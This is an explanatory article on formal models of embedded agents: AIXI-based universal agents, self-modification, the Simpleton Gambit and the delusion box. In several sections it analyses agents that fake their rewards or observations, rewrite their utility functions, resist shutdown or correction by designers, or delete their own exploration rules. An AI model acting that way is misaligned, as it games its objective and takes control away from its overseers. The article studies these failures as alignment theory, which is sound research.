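# Space-time embedded intelligence: formal agents whose own code lives in their environment

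## Agents outside their environment and agents inside it

Space-time embedded intelligence is a mathematical framework for intelligent agents that are part of the world they act on. In this literature, an agent is a program that chooses actions based on what it has observed, and its environment is whatever those actions can affect. Most formal models treat the agent as separate from its environment. In the space-time embedded model, the agent's program is a pattern of bits inside the environment, which runs the program and can alter or erase it.

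Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed the framework in one of four joint papers from 2011 and 2012. Orseau was then an associate professor at AgroParisTech in Paris, and Ring worked at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute near Lugano. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* mentions that the pair won two prizes at the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) conference, the Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize in 2011 and the Kurzweil Award for Best Idea in 2012.

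### The agent-environment loop

In the standard model, an agent and its environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, the environment returns an input that may depend on that action, and the agent updates its internal state. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, splits the input into an ordinary observation and a number called the reward, and sets the agent the goal of maximising the sum of future rewards. The agent and environment interact only through these actions and inputs, so nothing that happens in the environment can change the program that picks the actions.

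In the interview with MIRI, Orseau calls this arrangement dualist because the agent's "mind", the process by which it chooses, is outside the environment. The word comes from the philosophy of mind, where dualists hold that mind and matter are distinct. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison of the agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons, and has no reason to think the game is simulating him. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the same contrast with two characters, Alexei, who is outside his world, and Emmy, who is part of hers.

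An agent of the usual, dualist kind can still foresee some dangers to itself. In Orseau's example, the agent's sensors and limbs belong to the environment and only its brain does not, so it can predict that a falling anvil will crush its body and that it will then receive no rewards and perform no actions. He considers the dualist model fairly safe as long as the brain never breaks or ages, and no drug, heat, acceleration or magnetic field affects it. If one of these conditions fails, the agent may compute, and so choose, differently from how it assumed it would. Software is more exposed than a brain because source code is easier to tamper with. Orseau and Ring (2012) warn in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent which does not recognise that something might alter its computer or memory may tend toward very risky behaviour.

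### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

The agents that Orseau and Ring move into the environment are all based on AIXI, Hutter's model of a perfectly rational learner. AIXI does not initially know which environment it is in, so it needs a starting weight for each possible environment. These weights come from Ray Solomonoff's work.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) presents Solomonoff's question of how likely a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program, is to produce a particular string of bits when its input is a random program. If coin flips supply the program's bits, a given program q of length |q| has probability 2^(−|q|), so each extra bit halves the chance. A string that some short program can print, such as a million zeros, therefore has a high probability, while a patternless string has a very low one. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the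 length of the shortest program that prints it, which for most strings is very close to the length of the string.

This can be applied to agents by treating each program as a whole environment that takes in actions and puts out observations. Every program that fits the evidence keeps some weight, and shorter programs get more. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) credits the ideas behind this approach to Ockham, Epicurus, Turing, Bayes, Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Bellman. Epicurus contributed the rule of keeping all hypotheses that fit the evidence, Ockham the preference for simple ones, and Bellman the equation for planning ahead when the probabilities are known. Hutter combined Solomonoff's weights with this kind of sequential planning in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

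No computer can calculate these weights exactly. Orseau and Ring remark that an AIXI built to its definition would compute forever and never act. They use AIXI as a theoretical limit, because if an agent with unlimited computing power behaves badly in some situation, lack of computing power cannot be the explanation.

### The universal agent

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) generalise AIXI to a family of universal agents, each defined by a set of actions, a set of observations, a prior ρ, a utility function u and a horizon function w.

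The prior gives each program q a weight ρ(q), the agent's initial belief that q is the true environment. The history h is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and |h| is its number of steps. ρ(h) is the total weight of all programs that would have produced the observations in h, given the actions in h. Each surprising observation removes programs from this total, so ρ(h) can fall over time but never rises. The utility function scores any history between 0 and 1. The horizon function w(t, k) sets how much the utility at step k counts for an agent deciding at step t.

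The agent then chooses by three rules:

(1) next action = argmaxₐ vₜ(ha)

(2) vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · vₜ(hao)

(3) vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

Under rule (1), the agent takes the action with the highest value. Rule (2) defines the value of an action as an average over the observations o that might follow, each weighted by ρ(o | ha), the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs predicting o. Rule (3) scores the resulting history, multiplies the score by the horizon weight, and adds the value of the best next action. Repeatedly substituting (3) into (2) expands the whole tree of possible futures. The index t stays fixed at the time of the decision, while |h| increases along each branch of the tree. The 2012 papers use a single weight γₜ for each step in place of w(t, k), and these weights have a finite sum.

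In a simple example, the only candidate environments are two programs, q₁ of 10 bits and q₂ of 11 bits. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹¹, so q₁ has two thirds of the total weight and q₂ has one third. The agent can choose "stay", which brings a reward of 0.4 in either environment, or "try", which brings 0 in q₁ and 1 in q₂. Utility is the reward.

If only the next step counts, staying is worth 0.4 and trying is worth 1/3, so the agent stays. If the next two steps count equally, staying first teaches the agent nothing, so its best second action is to stay again, for a total of 0.8. If it tries first, then with probability 2/3 it sees a 0, which rules out q₂, so it stays at the second step and ends with 0.4. With probability 1/3 it sees a 1, which rules out q₁, so it tries again and ends with 2. Trying first is therefore worth 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 2, or about 0.93, which is more than 0.8, so the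 agent tries. The information has value only because rule (3) lets the second action depend on the first observation; neither u nor w contains a bonus for exploring.

The mathematics is less complete than the notation makes it look. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comments that Orseau hints at a wide class of utility functions in his general setting but does not develop it rigorously. Ring and Orseau label most of their 2011 results "statements" with "arguments", and use the word "proof" only where they have one.

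### Four utility functions

Four agents recur throughout the papers. They share rules (1) to (3) and differ only in u and w.

For the reward-seeking agent, each observation consists of a reward rₜ between 0 and 1 and some other information. Its utility is the latest reward, u(h) = r₍|h|₎. Its horizon function is w(t, k) = 1 if k − t ≤ m, for some constant m, and 0 otherwise. The two calculations above are the cases m = 0 and m = 1. AIXI is the reward-seeking agent whose prior gives each program q the weight 2^(−|q|).

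The goal-seeking agent has u(h) = 1 if it reaches its goal exactly at step |h|, and 0 otherwise. It can reach the goal at most once, and whether it has done so depends only on the observations. Its horizon function, w(t, k) = 2^(t−k), halves the value of success with each step of delay. If the goal in the example is to observe a 1, trying immediately is worth 1/3, while staying for one step and then trying is worth 1/6.

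The prediction-seeking agent has u(h) = 1 if it correctly predicted the latest observation, and 0 otherwise. It can predict, for instance, the observation with the highest probability under ρ. Its horizon function is the same as the reward-seeking agent's. When two steps count, staying twice gives a certain total of 2, while trying first gives an expected 2/3 for the uncertain prediction and 1 for the next, or about 1.67 in total. The prediction-seeking agent therefore stays, while the reward-seeking agent tries at the same horizon.

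For the knowledge-seeking agent, the utility is u(h) = −ρ(h), so a history scores higher the more programs it has eliminated. The horizon function is 1 if k − t = m and 0 otherwise, so only the agent's knowledge at one future moment counts. In the example with m = 0, and with weight measured in units of 2⁻¹¹, staying eliminates neither program and has a value of −3. Trying leaves 2 units with probability 2/3 and 1 unit with probability 1/3, for a value of about −1.67. The agent therefore tries immediately, even where the reward-seeking agent with the same m stays.

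A utility of −ρ(h) lies between −1 and 0, but the general definition requires a utility between 0 and 1. Using 1 − ρ(h) instead fixes this. If the interaction is certain to continue, the added 1 raises the value of every action equally and so changes no decision. But the sign of the utility matters if the agent gives some probability to its observations ending.

Orseau says in the MIRI interview that the 2011 knowledge-seeking agent is suited only to deterministic environments. It can mistake noise for information, and might watch an untuned television forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) discusses a later version that maximises its expected information gain about which environment it is in, rather than seeking unpredictable observations, which would leave it distracted by noise.

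### Learning agents and informed agents

Each of the four agents has an informed counterpart that already knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau define it by replacing ρ, only in rule (2), with a distribution μ that puts all its weight on the true program. The informed prediction-seeking agent still uses ρ to make its predictions, because with μ it would never get one wrong in a deterministic world and would have nothing to maximise. If q₂ is the true environment in the example, the informed reward-seeking agent tries from the first step and collects a reward of 1 every time.

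Ring and Orseau extend several of the 2011 arguments from the informed agent to the learning agent because they "expect" the learner's behaviour to converge to that of its informed counterpart. For reward-seeking agents this expectation can fail, as a small change to the example shows. If the reward for staying is raised to 0.6 and the horizon is still two steps, staying is worth 1.2 and trying about 1.07. The agent stays, learns nothing, faces the same calculation at the next step, and stays again. It never discovers that it is in q₂, where the informed agent earns 1 per step. A longer horizon would fix this case, but the problem would return if the reward for staying were closer to 1.

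The same thing can happen under less artificial priors. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* cites a result that AIXI can settle into suboptimal behaviour in certain situations. Orseau proves there that his knowledge-seeking agent converges to optimal behaviour for a class of horizon functions. An argument about an informed agent therefore transfers more safely to a knowledge-seeking learner than to a reward-seeking one.

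### Four steps into the environment

The universal agent as defined so far is still dualist. Its rules don't run on any physical machine, and it has a perfect record of the history.

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the agent rewrite its own code and let the environment read that code but not change it. They study situations such as the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment tempts an agent to give up its own intelligence. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the environment can also overwrite the code, and the agent can use a "delusion box" to tamper with its own observations. The code is now in the environment, but an external oracle, an imagined computer of infinite speed, still executes it.

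*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) lets the environment alter the agent's memory but makes its code safe again, in order to study memory on its own. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* begins with a space-embedded agent, whose code and memory the environment can both change while the oracle still does the computing. It then removes the oracle, so the environment also determines how much computation the agent gets.

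Even in the last model, somebody outside the environment has to choose the agent's initial program, within a limit on its length. The utility function that ranks the candidates need not appear in the program itself. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

| What the environment can do | Paper | What still stays outside |
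|---|---|---|
| Read the agent's code | Orseau and Ring, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011) | The oracle that runs the code; the memory; any power to overwrite the code |
| Read and overwrite the code | Ring and Orseau, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) | The oracle; the memory |
| Alter the memory | Orseau and Ring, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) | The code and its execution |
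| Compute the agent, and alter its code and memory | Orseau and Ring, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) | The choice of the initial program; the utility and horizon functions that score it |

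## Agents that can rewrite their own code

In the read-only model of Orseau and Ring's *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, only the agent can change its code, but the environment's responses can depend on that code.

An action in this model has two parts, an ordinary action and the program that will choose the next one. This makes the dualist planning rule unreliable. Rule (3) assumes that the agent will take the best available action after every observation, and an agent that has replaced its program may do something else. Ring and Orseau give a corrected rule in their companion paper, in a version that also allows the environment to overwrite the code:

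vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · [w(t, |h′|) · u(h′) + vₜ(h′c(h′))], with h′ = hao

Here c is the program in place after the step, and c(h′) is the action it will output. If only the agent can change its code, c is the program it chose. The formula no longer takes a maximum over actions, so the agent has to predict what its successor will do. The agent still scores every future with its present utility function u, even if c does not use u in that future.

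A dualist agent can lose reward, but at the next step it can always still make the best of what remains. An agent that can edit its own code can install a program that no longer optimises its utility function, and Ring and Orseau call such agents "mortal". After an agent dies in this sense, the oracle still executes a program that produces actions.

### The Simpleton Gambit

In the Simpleton Gambit, an agent can get a very high reward by turning itself into a simpleton, a program that outputs the same action whatever it observes. LessWrong's wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit* specifies a reward larger than any the agent could otherwise get, and concludes that a utility-maximising agent would accept the gambit.

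The offer depends on the environment being able to read the agent's code. An environment that saw only the agent's actions could never distinguish a simpleton from an intelligent agent that has decided to output 0 for the time being. Reading the code makes it possible to verify that the agent has given up its intelligence before the environment rewards it.

The four agents value different outcomes because each has its own utility function. How each agent behaves follows from its definition, if it knows the environment and plans with the corrected rule.

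Suppose a reward-seeking agent counts ten steps (m = 9) and can earn 0.8 per step on its own. If a simpleton receives a reward of 1 at every step, accepting is worth 10 and refusing 8, so the agent accepts. If the environment gives a reward of 1 once and nothing afterwards, accepting is worth only 1, and the agent refuses. Because rewards in this model cannot exceed 1, a single reward cannot make up for a long future of good ones, so the environment has to keep rewarding the simpleton.

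A goal-seeking agent does not value reward in itself. It agrees to become a simpleton if the environment would then show it the observations that satisfy its goal sooner than it could bring them about itself. Success is worth 1 if it is immediate and 1/8 if it comes three steps later. The agent loses nothing by giving up its intelligence, because intelligence is of no further use once it has reached its goal.

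The prediction-seeking agent would do better in a world that becomes predictable, for instance one that shows a simpleton the same observation forever. If the agent accepts the trade in such a world, it avoids the errors it would otherwise have made. An agent that already predicts its environment perfectly gains nothing from the trade.

Only information can tempt a knowledge-seeking agent. Suppose that each of its own experiments answers one yes-or-no question and so halves the weight of the remaining programs, and that the environment offers three such answers at once, followed by observations that provide no information. An agent that cares about its knowledge after two steps accepts, because its own experiments would give it only two answers by then, but an agent that cares about its knowledge after ten steps refuses, because its experiments would give it ten. To persuade the second agent,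 the environment would have to keep giving a simpleton information faster than an intelligent agent could learn.

None of these agents makes a mistake by its own standard when it accepts, but a learning agent can, because it may be wrong about the offer. According to LessWrong's entry, an agent that accepts a nonexistent gambit ends up with a very low payoff, since it can no longer act. In the reward-seeking example, if a false offer leaves the simpleton with nothing, the agent should accept whenever it thinks the offer is more than 80% likely to be genuine. If it could earn only 0.2 per step by itself, the threshold would be 20%. An agent that accepts a false offer cannot correct the error afterwards, because a simpleton does not respond to evidence.

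### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

The gambit seems to conflict with a well-known argument that intelligent agents protect their goals. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that goal preservation is a basic drive of any sufficiently intelligent system. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, restate his reasoning: an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions also pursue it, so it will not want to change its goals. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

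- The agent judges its options by the goal it has now.
- It foresees how a change to itself would alter its later behaviour.
- Its present goal is more likely to be achieved if its future self shares that goal.
- It takes the option that it judges best.

If all four hold, the agent does not change its goal. The argument does not establish whether the goal is good. The agent may still make any other change to its code, such as replacing a slow planning routine with a faster one.

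The premise about the future self is false in the Simpleton Gambit, because the environment is set up so that a successor with no goals serves the agent's present goal best. Most environments don't reward an agent for becoming less intelligent, so the premise is usually plausible. When it holds, whether an agent protects its goal depends on how it calculates the value of a rewrite, which Everitt and colleagues formalise.

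### Changing the policy and changing the utility function

Everitt and colleagues define two kinds of self-modification. In one, policy modification, an action is a pair (ǎₜ, pₜ₊₁), where ǎₜ is what the agent does to the world and pₜ₊₁ is the name of the policy that will choose the next action. The model uses names because if an action could contain any policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. Computer programs are a natural choice of names, but some policies then have no name, so the agent cannot select them.

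In utility modification, the pair is (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁), and the agent's next version acts optimally for the new utility function uₜ₊₁. This is just as powerful for almost any purpose, though it looks more restrictive. Without self-modification, every policy is optimal for the utility function that gives 1 whenever the latest action agrees with that policy and 0 otherwise. An agent can therefore bring about any change of behaviour by choosing a suitable utility function.

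Under these definitions, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine modifies its policy when it rewrites itself, which it does only after proving that the change is beneficial. A Mars rover also modifies its policy if it damages its computer by driving into a rock. Ordinary learning does not count as modification. For example, a reinforcement-learning program changes its estimates as it gains experience, but a fixed rule determines how it responds to each possible history.

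In these models, the agent can make any modification at any time, which exaggerates its powers. Everitt and colleagues exaggerate them deliberately, because an agent that doesn't modify itself when it could change anything also won't when it has fewer options.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

Three value functions differ in whose utility function scores the future and whose policy the agent expects to follow. In the formulas below, h′ is the history after the next observation, π is the policy under evaluation, πₜ₊₁ is the policy that the action installs, E is the average over possible observations, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later utility less weight.

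- Hedonistic: Q(ha) = E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γ · V(h′, π)]
- Ignorant: Q(ha) = E[uₜ(h′) + γ · V(h′, π)]
- Realistic: Q(ha) = E[uₜ(h′) + γ · V(h′, πₜ₊₁)]

A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but predicts its behaviour as if no rewrite could affect it. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts what the rewritten agent will do. Everitt and colleagues note that the value functions in Orseau and Ring's 2011 paper are equivalent to the realistic agent's.

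Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility is a reward that depends on making legal moves and winning. A bug in the interface lets the program type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1.

An example with one extra option shows how the three value functions can lead to three different choices. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the program receives an average reward of 0.6 per move if it keeps playing as it does now. Its future is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Just this once, it can also delete its search routine, which frees memory and raises the expected reward for the current move to 0.7, but leaves it playing almost at random afterwards. Or it can use the bug to set its utility to 1, which removes any reason to prefer one move to another, so it will also play almost at random. Random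 play yields 0.1 per move, so a future of random play is worth 1.

| Option | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play on unchanged | 6.0 | 6.0 | **6.0** |
| Delete the search routine | 6.1 | **6.1** | 1.6 |
| Set utility to the constant 1 | **10.0** | 6.0 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic program sets its utility to 1, because it expects to give every later position the highest possible score. The ignorant program deletes its search routine for a gain of 0.1, because it expects to keep playing as well as before and so values the deletion at 0.7 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.1. The realistic program predicts that it would play badly after the deletion, values it at 0.7 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.6, and continues playing unchanged.

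### The theorem for each agent

Everitt and colleagues prove that a policy that always sets utility to the constant 1 is optimal for hedonistic agents. Its value is 1/(1 − γ), the largest any policy could have. The policy remains optimal even if the agent correctly predicts its later behaviour, because the agent scores that behaviour with the new utility function. Such an agent violates the premise that an agent judges its options by its present goal. After the rewrite, the agent in the worst case cares only about surviving to enjoy its constant utility and resists any attempt to stop it. In a milder case, it is indifferent to being shut down.

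Everitt and colleagues distinguish an agent changing its own goals from wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the evidence or reward it receives. Yampolskiy (2014), drawing on Omohundro, suggests a loose definition of wireheading that includes counterfeiting, since counterfeiters produce money directly and avoid the work it is supposed to measure. Counterfeiters still want money, whereas a hedonistic agent changes what it wants, like someone who responds to poverty by ceasing to care about it.

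The theorem for ignorant agents concerns two policies that act identically on the world but install different successors at some step. If the policies and the utility function do not depend on past modifications, the ignorant value function gives both policies the same value, so the agent is indifferent between them. It may leave itself alone or install a disastrous successor, depending on how it breaks ties. In the chess example there was no tie, and a gain of 0.1 was enough to make the agent destroy its own ability. Everitt and colleagues remark that agents built on a dualist picture of the world are typically ignorant in this sense.

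*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments for learning algorithms, includes a similar trap. An agent has to reach a gold coin, but it can drink whisky on the way, which raises its exploration rate to 0.9 and makes most of its actions random. An algorithm that evaluates drinking as if it would act sensibly afterwards makes the same mistake as the ignorant agent. Sarsa, which learns the value of the policy it actually follows, including its random actions, can learn that drinking leads to poor performance. But Sarsa learns this from experience, and an agent that has accepted the Simpleton Gambit can no longer learn.

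The realistic agent has the strongest guarantee. If its first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy it later installs will also choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy acts optimally and a candidate successor would act suboptimally after some possible observation. The agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability, so this successor has a strictly lower value than the original policy. An optimal policy would not choose it, so the next policy is also optimal.

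The guarantee covers only what the agent actually does, so a successor may contain instructions that would be terrible in situations its actions never lead to. Everitt and colleagues also concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because the realistic value function is the same expected utility they use to measure performance. The theorem's contribution is to show that the agent's later versions keep to this standard without anyone enforcing it.

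It also strengthens an earlier result. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, defined an agent with at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that ignorant agents have such a policy too, but they also have optimal policies that do modify themselves, with bad results. Every optimal policy of a realistic agent is safe, so it doesn't matter how the agent breaks ties between them.

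### What the guarantee leaves out

Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent's value function accounts for the consequences and evaluates them with the current utility function. The "only if" is best read as a claim about guarantees, since an agent unaware of those consequences may still happen never to damage itself.

The theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs are independent of modifications, meaning that the agent expects the same observations from the same actions on the world whatever code it installs. Everitt and colleagues consider this reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. The Simpleton Gambit violates the assumption because, in the read-only model, the environment can read the agent's code and respond to it. A realistic reward-seeking agent that receives a reward of 1 per step as a simpleton and 0.8 otherwise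 will rewrite itself, which is the right choice by its original utility function. Its designers lose an intelligent agent, though they presumably wanted more from it than a high reward signal.

So the two papers are compatible. They use equivalent value functions but make different assumptions about whether the environment has access to the agent's code. If it does not, a realistic agent gains nothing by giving up its intelligence. If it does, the agent can gain by giving up its intelligence, and the realistic value function guarantees only that it will not do so unless what it gets in return is worth at least as much by its own utility function.

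The agent must also know what each modification does. *AI Safety Gridworlds* describes the results of Orseau and Ring, Hibbard, and Everitt and colleagues as applying to direct modifications with predictable effects on behaviour. Drinking the whisky does not fit this description, because the agent modifies itself through an action in the environment and has to discover the effect. Everitt and colleagues call learning about such effects an important next step for the theory.

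Some of the theorem's consequences are unwelcome even where it applies. If the designers got the original utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist correction for the same reason that it refuses to set its utility to 1. If they meant the utility function to improve as the agent learns what people want, the agent may prefer to rewrite itself so that it stops learning, because its later utility functions would lead it away from what it values now.

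An agent that can rewrite its own code may also delete the rules that make it explore. Designers sometimes make an agent try random actions so that it does not settle on a false picture of the world. In the earlier "stay" and "try" example with a reward of 0.6 for staying, a realistic agent would expect to gain by deleting such a rule, and would then never find out whether trying gives a higher reward.

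The theorem covers changes to the agent but not changes to what the agent observes. The realistic chess program will not replace its utility function, but the proof does not rule out that it could alter the chessboard program to receive high rewards without winning.

### Agents that make small mistakes

Real systems are least likely to satisfy the premise that the agent always takes the option it judges best. Without that premise, the ability to self-modify can harm even a realistic agent. It can make the performance of an imperfectly rational agent deteriorate exponentially, and can gradually misalign an agent that began with the right goals.

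Discounting is enough to produce the first effect. Suppose a realistic agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and can obtain a utility of 1 at every step, so that a perfect future is worth 10. Suppose also that it accepts any option whose value is within 0.1 of the best. If it cannot modify itself, it chooses afresh at each step and loses at most 0.1 each time. The discounted sum of these losses is at most 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so at every step the agent can expect at least 9 of the possible 10.

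If the agent can rewrite its code, it may install a program that works perfectly for 44 steps and then becomes a simpleton that receives no reward. Seen from today, the loss is 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the agent's tolerance. After the 44 steps, however, the agent has lost all future reward. An agent that could not modify itself would have reconsidered long before then. More generally, a loss that begins n steps from now can be as large as 0.1/0.9ⁿ and still seem acceptable today, a limit that grows exponentially with n until it reaches the whole value of the future.

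Making the agent more patient only delays the problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, a perfect future is worth 100, and the same tolerance of 0.1 rules out a program that fails after 600 steps but allows one that fails after 688.

Goals can drift in a similar way. A careless agent might replace its utility function with a slightly different one if the resulting loss is too small for it to care about. The next version measures losses by the new function and may accept another small change. No later version compares the result with the original goal, so the changes can add up.

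Other imperfections do not compound in this way. If an agent optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, the theorem for realistic agents still applies, with the wrong function in place of the right one, and the agent's successors keep the error unchanged. Similarly, an agent with a mistaken model of the world installs successors that are optimal according to that model, provided it is right about what its rewrites do. The ability to rewrite itself does not make such an agent perform worse, but its designers may find the error hard to remove.

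## Agents that can control their own inputs

A realistic agent keeps its utility function, but if that function scores observations, the agent can also raise its score by changing what it observes. Ring and Orseau study this possibility in agents whose code is still safe from modification, using an imaginary device they call the delusion box.

### How the delusion box works

The environment in this model consists of an inner environment, which stands for the world the agent is supposed to act on, and a delusion box between that world and the agent. At each step the agent outputs a pair ⟨d, aᵉ⟩, where d is a program for the box and aᵉ is an ordinary action sent to the inner environment. The inner environment returns an observation oᵉ, the box runs d on it, and the agent receives the result, o = d(oᵉ). At first d is the identity function, which leaves the observation unchanged.

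Suppose a robot earns reward for keeping a room at 20 °C, and the inner environment returns a reading of 14 °C and a reward of 0.3. One choice of d replaces only the reward, so the robot receives 14 °C and a reward of 1. Another replaces both the reading and the reward, so the robot receives 20 °C and a reward of 1. A third converts the reading to Fahrenheit, which changes the observation without losing information.

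The inner environment has no access to d, so it cannot penalize the agent for using the box. A learning agent does not know at the start that its actions have two parts. It assigns a probability, P(DB), to its environment containing a delusion box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for P(DB) to be as high as their arguments require.

### Faking a reward or a goal

Statement 1 is that the reward-seeking agent will use the box. Let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects without it. If the box exists, using it brings a reward of 1, so using it is worth at least P(DB). Not using it brings r̄ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, which is worth at most P(DB) · r̄ + 1 − P(DB). The first value exceeds the second when

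P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄)

With an average reward of 0.5, the agent uses the box once it thinks the box is more than 67% likely to exist. With an average of 0.9, the threshold is 91%.

The agent may start sooner, because the calculation is a worst case for the box. It assumes that trying a nonexistent box earns no reward, and that the agent would otherwise receive a perfect reward in a world without one. If the agent expects r̄ in those worlds too, it needs only P(DB) > r̄, a threshold of 50% in the first case.

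Statement 2 concerns the goal-seeking agent. Let |o⁺| be the length of the shortest string of observations that would satisfy the goal, and l the number of actions the agent needs to reach it without the box. The value of success halves with each step of delay, so faking is worth at least P(DB) · 2^(−|o⁺|) and the real plan at most 2^(−l). The agent uses the box no later than when

P(DB) > 2^(|o⁺| − l)

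If the faked string takes 3 steps and the real plan takes 10, the threshold is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.008. Saving seven steps multiplies the value of success by 128, so even a small chance that the box exists is enough. If faking takes as long as the real plan, the threshold is 1 and the agent has no reason, on this argument, to use the box.

### Prediction and knowledge

According to Statement 3, the prediction-seeking agent also uses the box. The argument is based on the number of errors the agent makes. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the weight of the programs that still fitted the history, because the observation that occurred had no more weight than the one the agent predicted. The agent therefore makes about −log₂ ρ(q) errors before identifying a program q.

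Suppose all the programs with a delusion box have a combined weight of 2⁻²⁰, and the true environment, which is one of them, has a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰. The agent needs about 20 prediction errors to become convinced that there is a box, but about 200 to learn everything about its world. Once programs with a box have more than half of the remaining weight, the agent can make the box output the same observation forever. It then predicts perfectly and never sees the parts of the world that would have surprised it.

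Given the same numbers, the knowledge-seeking agent instead does better by observing the inner environment than by watching a fixed output from the box. A fixed output looks identical in every world that has a box, so it cannot help the agent tell those worlds apart. The agent's utility is −ρ(h). Watching only a fixed output can never bring ρ(h) below 2⁻²⁰, while observing the inner environment can bring it down towards 2⁻²⁰⁰. Statement 4 is that the informed knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use" the box. It may still use the box occasionally, and it would lose nothing by using it to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

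The three agents that use the box differ in how much they can still observe of the world. The reward-seeking robot can fake its reward and still read the true temperature, whereas a goal-seeking or prediction-seeking agent generally has to replace the observations themselves. Ring and Orseau compare this with drug use, but note that the reward-seeking agent, unlike a human user, keeps its capacity to reason and its information about the world. That information becomes important when the environment can overwrite the agent's code, because the agent then behaves, they argue, like one whose only aim is to survive.

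### How much the four statements establish

Most of the four statements are not theorems, and Hibbard remarks that the arguments for them look formal but are incomplete as proofs. He adds that the arguments work for any prior, so the behaviour is not specific to AIXI.

The weakest premise of Statement 1 is the one about exploration. As in the earlier example, a reward-seeking learner that receives 0.6 for staying where it is may never try anything else, so it might never find the box. A safer statement is that a reward-seeking agent will use a box if it comes to believe in it strongly enough.

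Africa and Ting (2025) prove in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that an agent that already knows how to manipulate its reward does better by manipulating it than by working honestly, under three assumptions. The manipulating action always brings an expected reward of 1, the agent can take it in every state, and honest work brings at most r, where r is below 1. Manipulation then beats every honest action by at least 1 − r, however much the agent discounts the future. With r = 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.9, constant manipulation is worth 10, while one step of honest work followed by constant manipulation is worth at most 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. The result depends heavily on the action remaining available in every state. If manipulating its reward today could lead someone to remove that action tomorrow, the agent might have to do honest work to protect its access.

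Statement 4 is about the informed agent. It carries over to the knowledge-seeking learner only where Orseau's convergence proof applies, which is in deterministic environments.

### Whether knowledge can be faked

In his interview with MIRI, Orseau's general explanation for the difference between the agents is that an agent can easily fake rewards but not knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into its own observations. He suspects that knowledge-seeking is the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

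The untuned television is a counterexample for the 2011 agent. The agent does not know what the television will show, so Orseau's reason for expecting it to avoid self-delusion does not apply. He concedes in the same interview that one could regard watching the television forever as self-delusion.

Suppose that a television shows 8 random bits in each frame. The agent's hypotheses are deterministic programs, and about 1 in 256 of them by weight predicts any particular frame, so each frame eliminates nearly all the remaining weight. An experiment that answers a yes-or-no question eliminates only half of the weight, and repeating it eliminates no more. Because the agent measures knowledge by how much weight it eliminates, it rates the television as the better source of knowledge at every step.

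Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repair this by changing both the hypotheses and the utility function. The hypotheses now include environments that assign probabilities to observations, and the agent maximises its expected information gain, which measures how far the observations D move its beliefs about which environment q it is in:

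gain = Σ_q p(q | D) · log₂ [ p(q | D) / p(q) ]

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agent's earlier beliefs to its later ones. Researchers still work on the problem of noise, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), a paper on noise-robust exploration, derives an equivalent form:

gain = Σ_q p(q | D) · log₂ p(D | q) − log₂ p(D)

In the second form, the gain is the difference between how well the agent's updated hypotheses explain the observation and how well the agent predicted it beforehand. If every hypothesis treats a frame as 8 random bits, both terms are −8 and the gain is 0. The table compares this case with two experiments, for an agent that begins with two equally likely hypotheses.

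| Observation | Surprise, −log₂ p(D) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| A frame of 8 random bits | 8 bits | 0 bits |
| An experiment that always identifies the true hypothesis | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| An experiment that points to the true hypothesis 75% of the time | 1 bit | 0.19 bits |

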